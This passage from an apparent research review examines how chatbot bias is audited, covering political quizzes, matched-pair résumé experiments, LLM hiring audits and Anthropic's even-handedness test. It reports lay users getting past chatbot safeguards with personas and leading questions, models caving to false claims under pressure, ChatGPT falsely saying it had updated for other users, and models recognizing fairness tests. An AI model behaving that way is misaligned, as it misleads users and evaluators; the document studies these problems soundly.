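For the remaining tests, Röttger and colleagues kept two models that usually complied, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They reworded the opening question in ten ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". They also had the models write free text, such as a blog post, but still required a clear stance. GPT-4 then judged whether each text agreed with the proposition, and its judgments matched those of humans in at least 99 percent of the cases checked.

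| Propositions out of 62 on which the model | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| gave contradictory multiple-choice answers across ten wordings | 23 | 14 |
| mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| contradicted itself across ten free-text prompts | 13 | 10 |

The wording moved the overall scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral by about three points each. The test's two axes run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian views on the negative side. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), and Mistral from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

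Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. A single score from this test is very weak evidence of how far left a model is, but the direction of the lean did not change with the wording, at least for these two models in this format. Fraser's result differed because the direction reversed.

The free-text results are harder to interpret. Both models moved right on economic questions and toward libertarian positions on social ones, which might suggest that multiple choice exaggerates a left-wing lean. But the apparent shift to the right could also be an artifact, because every change between formats was from agreement to disagreement. If models simply agree more with statements in a quiz and disagree more in an essay, the political effect depends on which statements the quiz contains. About two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were from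 left to right, so agreement counted as left-wing for most of the economic statements on which the models changed their answers.

### What survives thirty wordings

An audit can guard against a chatbot's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content by including the opposite of each one, so that agreeing with both cancels out. Faulborn and colleagues did this with 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used three versions of each statement (original, reworded and reversed) and paired each version with ten different introductions. They put the resulting 30 variants of each statement to 11 models three times each, for 88,110 responses.

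The instruction-tuned models still leaned left across the different introductions, and no model of any kind was clearly on the right. The lean was modest, with GPT-4 close to the center and even the most biased models only about halfway to the extreme. Several models, most noticeably GPT-3.5, looked more biased on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. The one introduction that demanded a rating from 1 to 5 shifted the scores far more than the others, in no consistent direction.

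This is the best evidence in the dispute that the unstable scores reflect something real about the models, though the method may make it look stronger than it is. The researchers discarded about a third of the responses because their automatic grader classified them with low confidence. If hedged answers are harder to classify than one-sided ones, the remaining responses would make the models look more partisan than they were.

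Some of the reversed statements also aren't true opposites. One original statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, while its reverse calls for a democratic leader who is accountable to voters. Most people in mainstream parties would reject the first and accept the second, and a model that did the same would be scored as leaning to one side.

Kamal and colleagues raise a stranger problem with the Political Compass Test. They fine-tuned four small open models, which means training them a little further on new text. For each of four tasks, such as summarizing, they used one dataset with political content and one without. If the test measures political views, the political text should change the scores more.

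The neutral text changed the models' scores at least as often as the political text did. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 and the political text in 13. Each text significantly changed the economic score in 11. A second quiz, 8 Values, gave similar results.

Kamal and colleagues argue that such tests may not measure in models what they measure in people, because people don't change their answers after reading mathematical formulas or hearing a question framed differently. The claim about framing goes too far. Pollsters have known for decades that wording affects people's answers, and rejecting every test sensitive to wording would mean rejecting opinion polls too. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects people's answers but argue that models are much less stable.

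The fine-tuning result also differs from the others because fine-tuning changes the model, while rewording a prompt changes the test. Perhaps the extra training altered a general habit, such as how readily the model agrees with things, and this showed up in the quiz scores as politics. Or perhaps it weakened the earlier training that had shaped the model's political answers, in which case the quiz correctly detected a change. Only the first explanation would count against the test, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

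None of this means that models are neutral. An unreliable test is weak evidence of either fairness or bias, so a developer who reports a score near the center from one prompt deserves the same skepticism as a critic who reports a score on the left. Sensitivity to wording also can't explain every result, since GPT and Grok gave opposite answers to the same wording in the Convovo test.

### Prompts that people really type

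AI Snake Oil objects that tests using forced choices or jailbreaks could give stable results and still concern a situation that never arises. It argues that political bias matters mainly because a chatbot might nudge people during open-ended conversation, and people don't converse in multiple-choice questions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the 2023 paper to viral posts in which someone jailbreaks a chatbot into saying something offensive and then acts shocked.

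Being unrealistic doesn't by itself disqualify a test. The bogus pipeline was unrealistic too, but psychologists could check it against known facts.

An auditor may not need a jailbreak. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a contest in which 52 people tried to get biased responses from chatbots without technical tricks. They submitted 75 prompts, with responses from eight models. When the researchers tried the prompts on several models, 53 produced similar responses again. In the winning entry, models rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than one with acne. The researchers concluded that everyday wording was as effective at producing biased responses as expert attacks, some of which use strings of random characters that no ordinary user would type.

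People with no special skills got past the safeguards, which counts against the idea that bias stays hidden until an expert breaks them. It also weakens the claim that the safeguards fail under attack only in theory. The evidence is of limited use for political bias in particular, because politics was one of eight categories, which also included age, gender and disability.

The contestants weren't behaving like typical users, either. They were trying to win, and their strategies included assigning personas, asking leading questions and giving the model false information. These strategies are adversarial because they were used to draw out bias, even if they require no expertise. A contest also collects successful attempts, so it can't show how often someone who isn't looking for bias would encounter it.

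### Confessions under pressure

Some users try to make a chatbot admit that it is biased instead of measuring the bias themselves. Motoki and colleagues tried something similar in 2023, using a kind of developer mode to try to learn about any biased data or instructions. ChatGPT answered that it and OpenAI were unbiased. That denial is weak evidence, because a language model can't look up its training data or observe its own training. It can only produce a plausible account, and what is plausible depends on the conversation so far.

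After a long argument, agreement is the plausible way for a chatbot to continue the conversation. Sycophancy is strong enough to override facts. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. When a model gives way under pressure, its new answer may be more or less accurate than its first.

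The value of a confession depends on how much more often biased chatbots confess than unbiased ones. Suppose an insistent user could get a confession from 90 percent of chatbots that have the bias and from 80 percent of those that don't. Someone who initially gave the bias a 50 percent chance would then raise that to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, after a confession.

*Anthropic's Claude AI confesses it's been trained to protect Israel* (Cook, 2026) describes an exchange between Claude and John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat who founded the policy journal *Pearls and Irritations*. Menadue had asked Claude to summarize a report by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, on media coverage of the war in Gaza. By Cook's account, Claude attacked Albanese instead of summarizing her work. When Menadue questioned this, Claude replied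 that it had learned from Western media and US government framing, and that the resulting bias was structural.

Cook, a critic of Israel and of Western news coverage, warns his readers not to mistake Claude's admission for self-reflection. He points out that, by Claude's account, Menadue would get the same first response if he started again. Even so, Cook cites the admission when he describes the skew in Claude's sources. His headline also goes further than the statement he quotes, since learning from slanted text is different from being trained to protect a country. Claude's explanation may be partly right, because much of the text that models learn from is in English and from the West, but that wouldn't make it a report of what went wrong with this summary.

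Pressure from the other side has produced the opposite concession. In *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*, Pomerantz, who writes in support of Israel, asked ChatGPT whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. ChatGPT described the case before the International Court of Justice, the allegations by UN experts and others, and Israel's denials. Pomerantz then asked a long series of leading questions, most of which invited a yes. By the end, ChatGPT agreed that the genocide claims were more likely untrue than true. It also told him that it had updated its approach for other users, but a conversation can't do that because it doesn't change the model's weights.

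Broader evidence on Israel doesn't confirm Cook's view. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, put 8,600 questions to each of four AI systems, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*. The League reported the highest levels of anti-Israel bias in GPT and Claude, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns* (2025). The test used many more questions than Menadue's conversation, but it covered earlier models, and its result depends on what the League considers a fair answer about Israel, which Cook would probably define differently.

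Menadue's best evidence is Claude's first response, because he had made an ordinary request and hadn't yet argued with Claude. If Claude did criticize the author when Menadue asked for a summary, it failed at the task, whatever the reason. But that was one response about one contested public figure, and Claude may treat controversial authors on the other side of the conflict the same way. Asking for summaries of their reports, each in a new conversation, would test this better than questioning Claude further about its motives.

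## How discrimination research measures bias with matched pairs

Employers and landlords rarely admit that they discriminate, and some may not know that they do. Researchers therefore compare how an employer or landlord treats a matched pair, which is two applicants who are alike except for one feature, such as race. If employers keep inviting one kind of applicant to interviews and passing over the other, that is evidence of bias.

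Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that US federal guidance also allows a discriminatory motive to be inferred from differences in treatment, without an admission, though it is unclear whether statistics from an experiment alone could win a case.

An auditor who uses matched pairs can study how a chatbot handles requests it already accepts, without having to break its safeguards or forbid it to stay neutral. But the method has its own problems, which researchers have argued about for more than 30 years.

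### From paired testers to paired résumés

In-person paired testing is the older form of the method. In a housing test, an organization might send a Black tester and a White tester to the same rental agent, with the same stated income and the same request. Each tester separately writes down which apartments the agent offered and on what terms. Hiring tests work in much the same way, but the testers go to job interviews.

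Researchers match testers on traits such as age, height, dialect and dress, and train them for several days to behave alike. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the weaknesses that remain. Training cannot remove every difference between two people. The testers know what the study is about, so a tester who expects discrimination may act differently without meaning to. Testers are also expensive, so a study may have only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can skew the result.

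A correspondence experiment replaces the testers with written applications:

1. The researcher writes applications of equal quality.
2. She varies one signal, usually the applicant's name.
3. She assigns the names at random, so that any remaining differences between the applications don't consistently favor one group.
4. She records a response that she chose in advance, such as an invitation to interview.
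5. She compares the response rates of the two groups.

Using fictitious written applications avoids the risk that testers will act nervous or try to please the researcher, and thousands of applications cost less than a few trained testers. But the experiment covers only the first stage of hiring, so it can't show who would have got the job or at what salary.

### Two résumé experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They started from real résumés on job sites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted the results into a stronger and a weaker group. They took names that were much more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which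 many people didn't recognize as Black.

Most employers received four résumés, a stronger and a weaker one under White names and one of each under Black names. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names got a callback 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé also helped White applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, compared with an increase from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants.

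Kline and colleagues wanted to know whether discrimination is spread across employers or concentrated in a few. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large American companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted about 25 percent of applicants with White names, and having a Black name lowered that rate by 2.1 percentage points.

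Companies varied widely around the average. The 20 percent that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with no more than 5 percent of these identifications expected to be false.

They also varied politics by having some applicants list a political club from high school. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by a research network that helped fund the experiment, reports no statistically significant difference in contact rates along political lines. But only about 4 percent of applicants listed such a club, so the experiment could easily have missed a small penalty.

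### Counting the pairs

Suppose an auditor sends one matched pair to each of 500 employers. In 40 pairs only applicant A gets a callback, and in 15 only applicant B does. The other 445 employers call both applicants or neither. If b is the number of pairs that favor A, c the number that favor B and n the total, the net gap is

(b − c) / n = (40 − 15) / 500 = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The 15 pairs that favor B have to count, because employers sometimes choose between equal applicants for arbitrary reasons. Reporting only that 8 percent of employers favored A would treat all of that chance variation as bias.

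McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If employers had no preference, each of the 55 uneven pairs would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value of at least 11.4 less than 0.1 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 576 / 55, or about 10.5, and the conclusion is the same.

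The test doesn't show how precise the 5-point estimate is. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or about 1.5 points here, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 8 points. The test and the interval both assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs go to the same employer, the auditor has to account for the similarity in their results.

Subtracting one response rate from the other removes anything that affects both applicants equally. An employer who calls back nearly everyone and one who calls back hardly anyone can both have a gap of zero. The same subtraction is useful for auditing chatbots because a general tendency to agree, which distorts political quizzes, affects both halves of a pair.

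Averaging can hide bias when opposite preferences cancel out. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, because some companies favored men and others favored women. Across companies, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An auditor who averages a chatbot's results over many topics could miss bias in the same way.

### What employers infer from identical résumés

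The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made the best-known critique of these experiments in the early 1990s. They argued that in-person testers differ in ways employers can see but researchers can't. Written applications largely solve that problem, but Heckman and Siegelman's second argument applies even to identical résumés, because employers also guess what a résumé leaves out.

Suppose an employer calls every applicant whose overall quality clears a bar, c. Overall quality is the quality of the résumé, x, plus everything else the employer takes into account. That extra part averages zero in both groups, but it may vary more in one of them. If it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a callback is

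P(callback) = Φ((x − c) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Let σ be 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B. If the résumé falls one unit short of the bar, 16 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B get a callback. If it is one unit above the bar, the figures are 84 and 79 percent. The employer applies the same bar to everyone and thinks the groups are equal on average, but the experiment finds bias in one direction or the other depending on how good the researcher made the résumés.

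The economist David Neumark later proposed a correction that uses résumés of different quality. If better credentials raise callbacks less for one group, his method attributes this to a larger spread in that group, estimates the difference, and removes its effect. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better credentials helped Black applicants less. With callback rates around 10 percent or lower, a larger spread would have helped Black applicants, so the raw gap would understate the discrimination against them. Neumark applied his method to these data and still found discrimination.

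The correction assumes that employers value the same credentials equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see a Black name, which would violate this assumption.

The critique matters to someone who wants to know whether employers think less of Black applicants on average, since they need to rule out a difference in spread. It matters much less for the legal question, because an employer who treats an individual differently based on beliefs about his racial group is discriminating whether those beliefs concern the group's average or its spread.

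### What a name changes

A name can also suggest social class. In Massachusetts birth records, 61 percent of the Black girls with names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92 percent of the White girls. Employers might have reacted to class instead of race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether, within each race and sex, names associated with less educated mothers got fewer callbacks. If anything, those names got more. This is weak evidence against the class explanation because each group had only eight or nine names. Kline and colleagues used a longer list and also found no significant differences between first names within a group. Kline and colleagues conclude that the names mainly conveyed race and sex.

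Researchers disagree about what to call the result. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) argue in *What's in a Name?* that such an audit identifies the effect of names but doesn't directly identify the effect of race. They say a gap may show disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages one group without a sound justification. Kline and colleagues say they measure disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. They reason that the names changed the race employers perceived, and that acting on perceived race is disparate treatment.

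The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubts that researchers can vary race while holding everything else about a person fixed, because a person's race consists partly of the social meanings attached to names, neighborhoods, schools and ways of speaking. On her account, removing these to isolate race would leave nothing for an employer to discriminate against. Deciding that a gap is discrimination therefore takes both an experiment and a moral judgment about how people should respond to such signals.

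Defenders can correctly reply that an experiment needs to vary only a signal, and that the effect of a name on callbacks is well defined. But they concede part of her point, because the experiment measures how much the name matters, and someone still has to argue that it shouldn't matter. An auditor who switches the political side of a request to a chatbot has to make the same kind of argument, since the two sides' positions differ in more than their politics.

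### Hiring audits of language models

Language models now help screen job applicants, so researchers have given them the same tests they gave employers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish each group's selection rate relative to that of the group selected most often. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show why that comparison isn't enough. They had GPT-3.5 rate real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but White applicants succeeded more often when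 a 4 also counted. The estimates were imprecise, and they couldn't separate bias in the model from differences between the applicants.

Gaebler and colleagues then ran a correspondence experiment with 801 of the applications, which included résumés and interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. To check that the clues worked, they asked the models to identify each applicant's intended race and sex, and the models' accuracy was usually above 90 percent.

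The models generally rated women above men and minority applicants above White ones. For GPT-3.5, this held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow antidiscrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The *Supplemental Material* to the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers 11 models and reports resulting differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points. In the paper, the researchers suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias after pre-training caused the pattern, but they didn't test this.

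Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, such as what to pay for the person's bicycle or what salary to offer. They ran each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 responses. Names associated with White men got the best outcomes on the whole, and names associated with Black women the worst. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed the gap in most scenarios.

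The two results may be compatible. Gaebler and colleagues gave their models full applications, while many of Salinas and colleagues' prompts contained little besides the name, which left more room for stereotypes. In some prompts, Salinas and colleagues also asked for predictions, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election. If voters discriminate, an accurate forecast would be lower for a Black candidate, so a gap in those predictions doesn't necessarily mean the model is biased.

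Averages can hide bias here as well. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, and Black men 0.30 points lower. The gap between Black and White applicants almost disappears when averaged over both sexes, although Black men were at a clear disadvantage. These small differences can matter near a cutoff. If employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points.

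*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews research on India, where the results also conflict. One study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

Some of the disagreement may come from testing different models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same task. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of candidates with identical histories but different names, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Each model judged all 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time. The table lists five of the models, and a positive gap means the model favored White names.

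| Model | Released | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5's gap was about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored White names, nine significantly favored Black names, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

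Heckman and Siegelman's argument may explain the reversal. GPT-3.5 approved 91 percent of candidates, while most later models approved around half or fewer, and the group favored by a difference in spread can change as the approval rate changes. But GLM-5.1 approved 65 percent and still favored Black names, even though a larger spread among Black candidates should have hurt them at that rate. A difference in spread therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern. Changes in training are a more natural explanation, but the evidence for a general shift between generations is weak because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

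GPT-5.4 mini had almost no net gap between the races, yet its decision differed between the two names in 7 percent of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5's did. Either the names or random variation in the model's answers caused these differences, which did not consistently favor either race.

### Rating, ranking and recognizing the test

The format of the question may also explain the conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black, Hispanic and Asian names slightly higher scores than White ones. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian names slightly lower than White ones. Hispanic names probably ranked slightly lower too, while Black names showed no difference.

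Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the requests. When the requests were identical except for names associated with different races, nearly all the models split the money equally almost every time. He then disguised the test by giving each person a different story, and rotated names and stories across prompts so that he could still separate their effects. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores which group each model favored, so random differences add to it instead of canceling out.

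Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and fixed their main test before collecting data. They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

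In hiring, models rated Black names about 0.05 points higher than White names, roughly half the advantage Lukk had found, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. For hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty against Black names as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian names, but they couldn't rule it out for lending or triage. They also let models rank applicants as equal, whereas earlier audits had required a strict order. Part of the original reversal may therefore come from forcing models to choose between equal applicants, a familiar problem with political quizzes.

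Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about 0.11 positions. This effect was at least as large as any effect of race or sex, though the difference wasn't statistically clear. Similarly, Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT tended to agree with whichever party came first. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the positions so that every group came first equally often, which kept the order effect from being mistaken for racial bias.

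When the researchers reworded the prompts, one new version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the pairs were no longer matched, because the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When the researchers compared the same applications under both kinds of name, the effect shrank to 0.01. Collecting more data under that schedule would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

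Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a request containing identical applications under names associated with different races. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disguised requests. If a model ranks the applications equally in an obvious test, that might therefore show only that it recognized the test.

Equal treatment might also show that the model judged correctly. Models were just as reliable at ranking applicants equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the equal treatment wasn't specific to race. Lukk had found that models rarely split money equally when requests differed in why the person needed help, and took this as a sign that models treat race and gender differently from other traits. But the reason someone needs help is relevant to the decision, unlike a hobby. A fair judge would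 also treat otherwise identical applications equally and respond to relevant differences.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and measuring them with the same analysis, which the political jailbreak studies did not do. The analysis recovered 0.48 positions of an added 0.50 and 0.19 of an added 0.25, but it couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. This suggests that the method would probably have found a large bias but could have missed a small one.

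### Bias that stated views don't show

A model that ignores names can pass all of these tests and still respond to other signs of race. After Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, a simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used dialect to signal race in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They adapted the matched guise technique, which the psychologist Wallace Lambert had used in Montreal around 1960. Lambert recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in English and in French, then asked listeners to judge each speaker's character. The listeners didn't know that they were hearing the same people in both languages. Hofmann's team showed language models texts in African American English and texts with the same meaning in standard American English,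 and asked what the writers were like without mentioning race.

The models associated African American English with much more negative traits. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. But the models' answers were far more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly. According to Lukk's summary of the paper, training on human feedback appeared to widen the gap between these direct answers and the models' hidden bias.

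This result supports the assumption behind adversarial prompts, because training seems to have improved what the models said about a group more than how they treated its members. But Hofmann and colleagues found the hidden bias without a jailbreak, by comparing the models' responses to two ordinary texts.

The experiment is about race, and showing a similar gap for politics would require separate evidence. Dialect also suggests class, region and informality, so it is a less precise signal of race than a name. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects to see whether models are biased against nonstandard English in general. They found weaker effects, so a general bias is less likely to explain the whole result.

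The newest model they tested was GPT-4, and the hiring audits suggest that racial bias can vary a good deal from one model to the next. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests of recent models found no significant racial gap, but those tests signaled race with names, so a recent model could pass them and still treat people differently based on their dialect.

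## Matched-pair tests of political bias in chatbots

A résumé experiment works because an applicant's name shouldn't affect whether she gets an interview. A change in political stance, however, does change the chatbot's task. An essay in favor of a higher minimum wage needs different arguments and evidence than an essay against it, and two good essays may well differ in length and strength.

Auditors have adapted the method in two ways. Some ask the same question but vary the politics of the person asking. This is closer to a résumé experiment, because the effect of a tariff doesn't depend on who asks about it. Others send opposite requests on one topic and compare how well the chatbot handles them. That comparison is looser, since the evidence may favor one side, but it can catch bias that the first method would miss, such as a chatbot giving every user the same slanted account of tariffs.

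### The same question from different users

An auditor who invents the users knows exactly what differs between them. Timoneda did this with scripted small talk, and Törnberg and Schimmel did it with one sentence about the user's party. Real users reveal their politics less clearly, over months of conversations about work, family and the news, and ChatGPT's memory feature uses those conversations when it answers new questions.

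The Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton group, measured the effect of that memory in its audit of 160 ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms. The participants, who lived in five states with competitive Senate races, installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the current administration, how to vote and local election news. They also told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers never passed that information on to ChatGPT.

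The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory.

The repeated runs provide a noise baseline. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so an answer with memory would differ somewhat from an answer without it even if memory had no effect. Suppose the two kinds of answer are 0.6 points apart on average. If two answers without memory are already 0.5 points apart, memory accounts for only the remaining 0.1:

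memory effect = (average gap between an answer with memory and one without) − (average gap between two answers without memory)

The subtraction is necessary because these gaps measure only size, not direction, so noise inflates them, as may have happened in Lukk's funding test.

After the subtraction, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. In a separate calculation that kept the direction of the change, answers shifted toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The statistical evidence is strong for the change in slant (p < 0.001) but weaker for the shift toward the user's party (p < 0.05). The researchers describe all their results as preliminary.

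Individual answers sometimes moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. The Ohio answer became neutral by moving toward the user's party, so such a shift doesn't always make an answer more partisan.

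The only two outright voting recommendations came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory causes endorsements. If half the answers used memory and it made no difference, both recommendations would still come with memory on about a quarter of the time.

Each user's account supplied answers with memory on and with memory off, so differences between users can't explain the effect of memory. But the audit doesn't show that politics alone caused that effect. ChatGPT may remember that somebody farms, has a chronic illness or lives near the border, and any of these could reasonably change an answer about a Senate race. The comparison may also miss some personalization, since chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. And if ChatGPT leaned the same way with memory on and off, the comparison wouldn't detect it.

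### Opposite requests on the same topic

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test checks for a political lean that all users would encounter. It covers 150 topics in American politics, each with two opposing positions. Each pair of prompts makes the same kind of request for both positions, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or a summary of supporting research. There are nine kinds of request for each topic, which makes 1,350 pairs.

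According to Anthropic's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both replies in a pair and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50 percent. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

The grader judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their originality and execution, and explanations by their accuracy, clarity and completeness. A pair of essays of equal length can therefore fail if one has statistics and expert testimony while the other has vague generalities.

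The test scores refusals and, separately, how often replies acknowledge opposing perspectives. The second score can reveal a chatbot that always hedges, but it is less useful for finding one that hedges selectively, because Anthropic averages the two replies in each pair. Adding a strong counterargument to one side's essay and none to the other's could produce the same score as adding a moderate one to both.

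The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the better reply. If a model scores 95 percent, about 68 of 1,350 pairs are uneven. If each side gets the better reply in 34 of those, the model is inconsistent but has no overall lean. If the left gets the better reply in 60 and the right in eight, the net gap is (60 − 8) / 1,350, or about 3.9 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a value of about 40, far beyond what chance would explain. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, although nine of them come from each topic. An auditor could report the direction from the grader's existing verdicts without running a new test.

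When Anthropic published the test in November 2025, it reported these scores:

| Model | System prompt included | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The comparison wasn't quite equal because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5's lower score therefore can't show that ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt, treated users less fairly than Claude did.

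Newer models have since replaced these, and the newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories and requests to persuade the user. Later that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

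These gains are plausible, but the test can measure little further improvement because a score of 98.3 percent leaves only about 23 uneven pairs. The prompts are also public, so a developer could train on them and raise its score without making its chatbot fairer on other topics.

### Who grades the chatbot

Anthropic wrote the test, trains Claude toward a similar standard and uses Claude to grade the replies. This is a conflict of interest, though Claude did not top the 2025 ranking. Anthropic also checked a sample of the grades with other models. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92 percent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time.

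Those percentages look better than they should, because most pairs are even-handed and two careless graders who passed nearly everything would usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

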